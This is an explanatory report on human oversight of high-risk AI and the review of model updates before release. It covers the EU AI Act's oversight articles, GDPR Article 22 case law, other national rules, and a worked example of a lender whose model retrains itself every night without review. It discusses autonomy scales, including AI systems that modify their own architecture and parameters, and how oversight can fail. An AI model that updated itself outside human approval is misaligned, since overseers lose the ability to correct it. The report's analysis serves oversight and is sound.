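# Human oversight of high-risk AI and the review of model updates before release

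## What do human oversight, high-risk AI and autonomous updates mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. Several legal regimes require it for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to stricter legal duties because of what they do, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one such requirement. Pre-release review is a separate safeguard, required by fewer laws, in which someone other than the maker of a changed model checks the new version before it goes live and has the power to refuse it.

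An autonomous update is a change to a running model that takes effect without a person approving it. A system can therefore have human oversight but no human review of its updates. After an autonomous update, the overseers are working with a different model from the one they learned to oversee, and they may not have been told.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and give them the means to step in. Having a person nearby is therefore not enough. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

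### The model and the system around it

A model is a computed rule that turns inputs into outputs. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the rule. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The architecture determines how the numbers combine.

A hypothetical lender offers consumer loans. It has trained a model on the records of earlier borrowers. The model receives what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and past payments, and returns a score for the chance that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The score alone does not approve or refuse a loan. Other software collects the application, compares the score with a threshold and shows a loan officer a recommendation. The model and this software together make up the AI system.

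People often blur the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, even in official documents. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, the configuration that connects them and any further components.

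They then sort the parts of a modern chatbot by this test. The model includes its weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to a finished model. The system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the database the chatbot looks things up in, and the setting that governs how it picks its words are outside the model. Filters that block certain inputs or outputs can be inside or outside the model, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. An agent, a system that acts over many steps, usually also has a memory store, which is part of the system but not the model.

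Any of these parts can change, and a change outside the model can affect the system's behavior as much as retraining. If the lender moves its threshold, it refuses different people even though the model's parameters are the same. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat for producing obscene material. The court found the system's developers at fault because components around the model had led it to produce the material. An assurance that the model has not changed therefore doesn't show that the system will behave as it did before.

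The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws borrow, observes that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment" (quoted by Sun and colleagues). A model with fixed parameters is static, or "locked" in medical regulators' terms. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use. The AI Act covers both because, under its definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reproduce that definition.

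The lender's model is adaptive. Every night it retrains on the latest repayment records, and the new version replaces the old one before the branches open. No one approves the replacement. The lender retrains the model because borrowers and the economy change, and a static model loses accuracy as they do, a process known as drift.

### Why the label "high-risk" follows the use

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. The high-risk category applies to systems, so a model's sophistication does not make a system high-risk.

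An AI system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is that its intended purpose matches a use on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

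Whether a credit system is high-risk depends on whom it assesses and why. In its non-binding draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a system that scores a person for a consumer loan or a mortgage as high-risk. It excludes systems that use balance sheets to assess only companies, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and systems that solely monitor loans the bank has already granted. The hypothetical lender's system is therefore high-risk. A second lender's system with exactly the same parameters would not be high-risk if the lender used it only to watch its existing loans for early signs of trouble.

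A system's capabilities can still indirectly make it high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion.

Adding a human does not change a system's high-risk classification either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose a system serves, and oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, and the human role can help to prove that a task qualifies. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a provider cannot obtain it simply by requiring a human sign-off.

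The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The lender built its model for itself, so it is both. If it had bought the model, the vendor's engineers could change a system that the lender's staff have to oversee. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the deployer's daily operation as taking place within a longer period during which the provider remains responsible for updates.

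### Where a person can stand

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each decision, by watching it run and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by approving new versions before release. The first is usually called being "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". Sources differ on a third term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, while *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "in command" for whoever holds ultimate authority. Someone in either role might approve new versions, but neither term requires it.

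Baum and Laux replace the picture of a loop with a test of whether the system produces any output when the person does nothing. If it doesn't, the person is a gate. If the system carries on by default and the person can interrupt it, the person is a switch. They point to two neighbouring levels on an influential scale of automation from 2000. At one, the computer acts if the human approves; at the next, the human has a limited time to veto. The levels look almost alike, but if the human does nothing, the computer acts only at the second.

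By this test, a loan officer who must sign every loan is a gate for loans. A reviewer of new versions is a gate for releases, but once a version is live, it scores every applicant without further help from the reviewer. Someone who only watches approval rates is a switch.

These people cannot replace one another, mainly because they see different things. The loan officer sees one applicant at a time and can catch a misread payslip or an unusual hardship, but does not see how the previous version of the model would have assessed the same applicant. High volume also makes the officer's review less effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates case-by-case approval as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when cases come fast. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops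 in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was small and recorded how the work felt more than how many errors got through, but a loan officer with a full queue would probably have a similar experience.

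Some faults, such as unequal treatment of two groups, show only when someone compares many decisions. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks. Baum and Laux note that only a person who can step in before an output takes effect can alter that decision. A review of last week's loan decisions can therefore improve only later ones.

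Unlike the other two overseers, a reviewer of new versions can run the old and new versions on the same applications before either result affects anyone. But the reviewer can't test future applications, and a version that was sound at release can drift afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends layers of oversight, with monitoring as the general rule and case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

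### Who makes a change, and who lets it through

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the authority to make decisions from the authority to change whatever makes them. Tan writes about software inside computer systems, such as the code that chooses what to keep in a fast memory, but the distinction also applies to lending. A model can score every applicant without having authority over its own parameters. Tan also separates the decision that produces a candidate version, a changed model that has not yet replaced the one in use, from the decision that admits it into use.

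Updates fall on a scale according to whether people or software make those two decisions. At one end, people both make and approve the change. For example, an analyst at the lender retrains the model in spring, and a colleague tests the frozen result before it goes live. In the middle, software makes the change and a person approves it. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a model that explains security findings. The first four stages run automatically in an isolated research environment, and then the process stops until a human approves promoting the new model. At the other end, software both makes the change and puts it live, as the lender's nightly job does.

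Developers have drawn finer scales, on which the key distinction is between needing a human's approval and only notifying one. *ARYA* (2026), which describes one developer's AI architecture, defines six levels of autonomy. At the third, the system acts after a human approves. At the fourth, it acts by itself and notifies the human, whose title changes from "approver" to "monitor". At the sixth, it may modify its own architecture, algorithms and parameters, subject to machine-checked proofs and a built-in safety component, and the human becomes an "auditor". An update is still autonomous if a human is only notified of it, or if it goes live at a set time unless somebody objects.

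A system can also move along the scale as its operators come to trust it. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a proposal for automating software releases, starts by letting an AI agent only make recommendations. The agent may act with human approval once 85% of 30 recommendations have proved accurate. It may act on its own within narrow limits once approvers have agreed with 90% of 50 actions. Full autonomy, with a kill switch and continuous audit, requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. Basing autonomy on a track record is sensible, but 100 deployments provide little evidence about a failure that occurs once in several hundred.

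The depth of a change is separate from who approves it. In Tan's ranking of depth, from lowest to highest, a self-tuning system adjusts its parameters or settings, a self-rewriting system changes its own code, and a self-architecting system changes its basic design. The lender's retraining is at the lowest level, yet it is fully autonomous. An AI agent that rewrote the whole scoring program but needed a person's approval to release it would be making a far deeper change with less autonomy.

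*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* describes an update that happened without any action by the operator. Midway through a test run, an automatic migration of model files changed the weights behind two of the configurations being compared. This meets the definition of an autonomous update, even though no one had set out to build a self-updating model. The proposed remedy is to record which model produced each response and discard any run in which the model changed or the record is missing.

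### A bad night at the lender

Suppose that one evening a payment company sends the lender an incomplete file. The lender's records now show many borrowers who paid on time as having missed an instalment, and most of them are people paid weekly. The nightly job trains on those records, and by morning the new version rates weekly-paid applicants as worse risks than the old one did. Nothing has crashed, and the scores look normal.

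The loan officer is the first member of staff who could notice the problem, when the day's first weekly-paid applicant applies, but is unlikely to do so. The screen shows a high risk for one person, with no earlier score for comparison, and the officer will override it only if the rest of the application plainly contradicts it. The applicant learns of the refusal quickly but cannot know that the answer would have been different a day earlier.

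An analyst who watches approval rates might notice a steep drop that evening. A drop that is slight or confined to one group could take weeks to notice, and the analyst may never see it without breaking the figures down by how people receive their pay. The analyst can at least act on the whole system, by halting it or returning to an earlier version (a rollback).

Repayment records take even longer to reveal errors, and they reveal only mistaken approvals. This fault makes the model too harsh, and an applicant the lender rejects leaves no repayment record to show that the refusal was wrong. If the fault had made the model too lenient, defaults would have begun to appear some months later.

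Only a reviewer who checked each new model before it went live could have caught the change before it affected any applicants. The reviewer would have compared both versions on the same past applications and asked why weekly-paid applicants fared worse under the new one. The lender has no such reviewer, and its nightly job installs each new model automatically. If the payment company sends a corrected file the next day, the following night's training may remove the fault. Unless the lender keeps a copy of every version, the model that refused those applicants will then be gone before anyone thinks to examine it.

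## Which laws require human oversight of high-risk AI, and what must the overseer be able to do?

Laws on human oversight mostly concern people in the position of the hypothetical lender's loan officer, who could reject a bad score but could not see that the model had changed overnight. These laws apply while a system is in use and require that somebody can understand its output, reject it or stop the system.

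The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a European loan applicant relies mainly on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions. South Korea, the US federal government, Colorado and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) have also written rules.

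| Law | Whom it binds | What a person must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Understand and monitor the system, reject or reverse its output, stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people using personal data | Reconsider an automated decision when the affected person asks | Has applied since 25 May 2018 |
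| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Manage and supervise the system; the Act lists no specific powers | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Intervene in the system's use and review contested decisions | Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Companies using AI for important decisions about consumers | Review an adverse decision on appeal, if technically feasible | A 2025 amendment set the start for 30 June 2026 |
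| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Each state decides | Takes effect after five ratifications |

### Designing a system that people can oversee

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both correct use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a provider can foresee that loan officers will treat an amber warning as a refusal, it has to plan for that even if the manual forbids it.

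According to the article, oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements. A separate article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a provider cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that a loan officer will catch the mistakes.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a vendor of lending software might build a screen that shows the main reasons for a score and tell its customers to limit how many files each officer handles in a day. The Act sets no standard set of measures because they have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

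The deployer learns about these measures from the instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, the instructions must describe the oversight measures, the accuracy the deployer can expect and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also list any changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed, and an overseer may first learn from this list that the model will change.

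### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
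- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

No single employee at the lender is likely to have all five, because the loan officer handles individual cases and the analyst watches the overall pattern. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so the lender could divide the work between the loan officer and the analyst.

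Awareness of automation bias differs from the other four because it concerns the overseer's own thinking. A provider can supply a warning or a training module, but experiments are needed to show whether awareness makes people better at catching errors.

The overseer may override the system "in any particular situation", and the article does not require the overseer to prove first that the system is wrong. An officer who can only attach a comment to an automatic refusal does not have this power. Reversing an output means undoing it afterwards, which for a refused applicant would mean reopening the application.

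A stop button should leave the system in a safe state. If the analyst halts the lender's system, dozens of applications may be waiting for a score. Rejecting them all by default would not be a safe state. Holding them for manual review would be safer, provided the lender has enough staff to do it.

Article 14 generally allows oversight by someone who can step in when needed (a "switch", in Baum and Laux's terms) and does not require someone to approve each decision before it takes effect (a "gate"). A lender could therefore send out refusals automatically and still comply, as long as its overseers could detect problems, reverse decisions and stop the process. Article 22 of the GDPR would be a more serious obstacle to automatic refusals.

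None of the five abilities lets the overseer refuse a new version of the model. The analyst could stop the lender's system the morning after the bad update, but Article 14 would not have required anyone to approve the update beforehand. Separate rules in the Act cover some modifications to approved systems. An unannounced update can still create a problem under Article 14, because overseers have to understand the system's capacities and limitations throughout its use.

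### The deployer's duty to appoint competent people

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These are separate conditions. A well-trained junior officer lacks authority if a manager forbids departures from the score, and even a well-designed control is then useless. A senior officer who has full authority but must clear 200 files by evening probably lacks support, although the Act does not define the word.

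In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxed the AI Act's general rule on staff knowledge of AI. Companies now have to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A stricter rule still applies to high-risk systems, whose deployers must ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence.

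Deployers may organise their own staff, but they must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). Deployers must report serious incidents immediately.

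Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law fulfil the duty to monitor by complying with those rules. The lender's analyst might therefore work mainly from banking rules. Complying with them does not fulfil the separate duty to assign competent overseers.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act distinguishes input data, from which a system produces an output, from training data, which adjust its parameters. The payment company's faulty file caused harm through retraining, so this duty would not cover it. The lender would be responsible for the file as the system's provider, under the Act's requirements for training data.

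Deployers must tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. These logs could help an investigator find out which applicants the lender scored on the day after the bad update. However, Article 26 does not require deployers to keep a copy of each model version, so the investigator might have the scores without the model that produced them.

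### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stronger check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. For example, a camera system might check faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The Act treats biometric verification as a different task, such as when a passport gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph.

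A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule is a form of the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree to an action. For example, if a security company's system matches a visitor to a list of banned people, the company may not turn the visitor away on one guard's agreement alone.

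The word "separately" suggests that the second person should examine the match afresh and not just endorse the first person's conclusion. The article does not specify how to ensure this and does not, for example, bar either person from seeing the other's answer. The check is traceable because the system's logs must identify the people who verified the result, the database searched, and the input that led to the match, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

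The two-person rule does not apply to some of the most likely users, those using systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature can therefore remove the check for an entire area of policing, but a police force cannot waive it on its own.

Article 26 also limits how police use biometric identification after the event, for example on recorded footage. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, and they must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the linked personal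 data. They may never rely solely on the system's output to take a decision that harms someone's legal position.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) applies to individual outputs, not to new versions of the model. Suppose an overnight update makes a face recognition system worse at telling older women apart. The next day's reviewers would receive more false matches, and they might reject some and confirm others. Both could follow Article 14(5) exactly without learning that the update had caused the problem, and neither would have had the power to block the update.

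### When the AI Act's duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include consumer credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2027 date applies to the hypothetical lender.

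The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) listed three available drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the other standards were still in preparation. Providers therefore had no draft standard devoted to human oversight.

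The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. The same rule applies to further units of the same type and model, as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but the Regulation sets no such deadline for private companies. If the lender launched its system in 2026, whether the Act covered it would depend largely on whether nightly retraining counts as a significant change in design. The Regulation's explanation of the grace period does not mention retraining.

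The 2026 Regulation removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

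### When does a human reviewer count?

A company could appear to have human oversight by employing someone who approves whatever the system recommends. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a credit-scoring system stays high-risk whether or not the loan officer can overturn its scores. The draft also describes human oversight as a prerequisite for complying with the high-risk rules. A reviewer who cannot change the result in practice is therefore a compliance problem under both Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the system, and Article 26, which requires that they have the authority to do their job.

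Those guidelines cover classification. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements themselves, including Articles 14 and 26, and these would be the natural place to explain how much practical freedom a reviewer needs. Some national authorities have begun their own work. *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, is a guide to Article 14.

European courts and regulators have already faced this question under the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an online refusal of credit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain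 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities addressed that risk in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

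The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

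The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape Article 22 because it had not refused the loan, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

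The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to rely on a loan officer at the end of the process. In that case, one company produced the score and another used it, whereas the hypothetical lender does both. A court would probably still look at what the lender's officers do with the score. If they reject nearly everyone below the threshold without considering anything else, their signatures do little to show that a person made the decision. The argument that a person decided is much stronger if the officer weighs the payslips and the applicant's explanation, and is free to approve the loan.

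Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers over alleged fraud and said that its staff had examined the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for some of the drivers, Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not just a statement that people took part.

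In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a larger set of deactivations. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. This happened between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

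The regulator found that no human intervened in these decisions. That makes the case simpler than the one before the Court of Appeal, where the parties disputed how much the human contribution counted. The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer, but it does not settle how much a reviewer has to do. Uber has appealed (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). The company considers the amount disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions.

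Hennis, writing for a consultancy, argues that the duty under Article 22 falls on whichever organisation makes the decision about the person, regardless of who built the model. A company that buys its software therefore cannot leave the human review to the vendor. This is sound advice for buyers, but under the SCHUFA judgment the supplier of a score could itself be the one making the decision.

Hennis also proposes practical tests. Reviewers should see why the system flagged a particular person, have enough time and standing to disagree, and depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can. The last test is hard to interpret, because a low rate of disagreement may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the system is usually right. A better check would be to give reviewers some cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

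Like the AI Act's oversight duties, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people. A loan officer with real authority could satisfy it even if the lender had released a bad update the day before and nobody had reviewed the new model.

### Oversight duties beyond the EU

Like the AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act applies stricter duties to a list of "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan screening. Businesses that offer high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also have a plan for managing risks and, as far as technically feasible, be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them.

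The Korean Act's general duty took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's more detailed one. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. The Act itself has no equivalent of Article 14(4), so a Korean lender must provide human supervision, but the statute does not specify that the supervisor must be able to reverse a score or press a stop button.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the staff who operate these systems to interpret the output and act on it. They must also provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should have access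 to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

OMB gave agencies 365 days to put these practices in place and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would increase the overall risk. The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it would cover an agency that used AI to decide on benefits but not a private lender. A later administration can withdraw it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

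Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, applies to private companies that use AI to make, or as a substantial factor in making, important decisions about consumers in areas such as lending, employment and housing. If the decision goes against the consumer, the company must offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would not be in the consumer's best interest, for example because delay could endanger someone's life. Human review happens only after the decision and only if the consumer appeals, so a refused applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake may never ask for it.

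The Colorado duties were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed them to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on changes to the law's content. The next opportunity to rewrite the law was the 2026 session. The 2024 text shows the law's original design, so companies should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 version.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty between states that opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to ensure adequate oversight of AI systems, suited to the context and the risks. Each party must also provide effective safeguards for people whose human rights a system significantly affects. The treaty's explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example of such a safeguard. Governments decide how to put these requirements into practice,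 and they have more freedom in how they apply them to private companies than to public authorities. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states. A country that has signed but not ratified it is not yet bound by these requirements.

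## Why do lawmakers want human oversight, and does it work?

Lawmakers have given five main reasons for wanting a person to oversee high-risk AI: to catch errors that testing missed, to handle cases nobody foresaw, to keep someone accountable, to give affected people a hearing, and to respect their dignity. An overseer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a loan officer can give a rejected applicant a hearing but never spot a faulty score. Most experiments have tested only whether people catch errors, and the results are discouraging.

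### What lawmakers expect a person to add

One argument for human oversight is that people can catch errors that testing misses. Under Recital 73 of the AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles), people should be able to ensure that a high-risk system is used as intended and that its effects are addressed throughout its life. Overseers can catch errors only if they can tell a bad output from a good one, which usually requires information the model lacks. An officer who sees only the figures the model has already processed has little basis for correcting it.

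According to Recital 93, deployers are best placed to understand how a system works in practice, and so to identify risks that the provider did not foresee. This is a reason to expect people to handle unforeseen cases. An officer may know, for example, that a local factory has closed for a month of repairs and that its workers' missed payments are temporary. But the officer must first notice that a case is unusual, and a model's score for an unusual applicant looks the same as any other score.

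The argument about answerability predates current AI. In 1992, while drafting the data protection law that preceded the GDPR, the European Commission warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. The law was meant to keep that responsibility with a person, which is fair only if the person had a real chance to decide otherwise.

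The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision so that they can get a hearing, and Recital 71 adds that they should be able to receive an explanation. In its first draft of the GDPR's predecessor, in 1990, the Commission was concerned that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone, leaving them no way to influence the decision. A hearing helps only those who know they can ask for one, and only if the reviewer is free to change the outcome.

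Dignity is the only reason that does not depend on people being good at finding mistakes. Recital 27 of the AI Act describes AI as a tool that should serve people and respect their dignity and autonomy. Recital 61 applies a similar idea to courts, where AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. Someone who holds this view could want a human judge even if a machine were more accurate, but the judge would still have to actually consider the case.

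Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) mention another motive in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*: people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved. Greater trust serves the Act's aim of encouraging the use of AI, but it is a poor reason for oversight on its own, because trust may rise whether or not the human catches anything.

### Thirty seconds per file

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective. As Faas and colleagues summarise them, the overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk (epistemic access), control over their own actions (self-control) and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

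Suppose the lender gives its loan officer 30 seconds per file, or 120 files an hour. The officer can override the score with a button, so they seem to have causal power. But if each override requires a written explanation that takes five minutes, it uses up the time for ten other files. The officer still has the authority to disagree with the score but rarely has time to do so.

The short review time limits epistemic access most. In thirty seconds, the officer can read the score and perhaps notice that someone has entered an annual salary as a monthly one, but cannot open the payslips or phone an employer. The officer will also probably see the score before forming an independent opinion.

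Self-control can fail without any misconduct. Sterz and colleagues point to conditions such as fatigue, and an officer will have worked five hours without a break by the 600th file.

The officer's intentions depend partly on how the lender assigns blame. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the file shows who approved the loan, but a mistaken refusal leaves no repayment record that could reveal the mistake. A cautious officer therefore has a reason to agree with the model, and a target for files per hour adds another.

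The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, addressed this problem of motivation in draft guidance in June 2026. It describes meaningful oversight as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes.

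More time per file would help, but the lender could also choose the files better. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases, rather than check everything. The lender could send its officer 40 files near the approval threshold, with about ten minutes for each. But this plan can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a bad update pushes weekly-paid applicants far below the threshold, the officer will never receive their files.

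### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Whether oversight works depends on the standard. Gaube and colleagues describe three, in increasing order of difficulty: a person can take over when the system fails, can detect its errors, or can work with it so that the two together perform better than either alone, which they call synergy.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Showing people an explanation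 or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

These experiments are out of date as a measure of AI, since they used systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The pattern is still informative, and arithmetic shows how it can arise. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of files. The officer corrects half of these but also overrides 3% of the correct scores. In 1,000 files, the officer fixes 25 errors and introduces about 28, so the lender would have made slightly fewer mistakes without the officer.

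More generally, let *e* be the share of files the model gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors the officer corrects and *f* the share of correct scores the officer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If *e* is 5% and *d* is 50%, the officer can spoil at most 2.6% of the correct scores before doing net harm. If a better model makes mistakes in only 1% of files, the limit falls to about 0.5%. The same officer, with the same skill, can therefore go from useful to harmful because the model improved. But the formula counts all mistakes equally, while the laws are mainly concerned with serious harm. An officer who adds several trivial errors but prevents one disastrous one may still be worth having.

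Errors are also harder to see when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading loan files is a different task, but an officer also has less reason to expect a bad score after finding 99 sound ones in a row.

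#### Discriminatory recommendations

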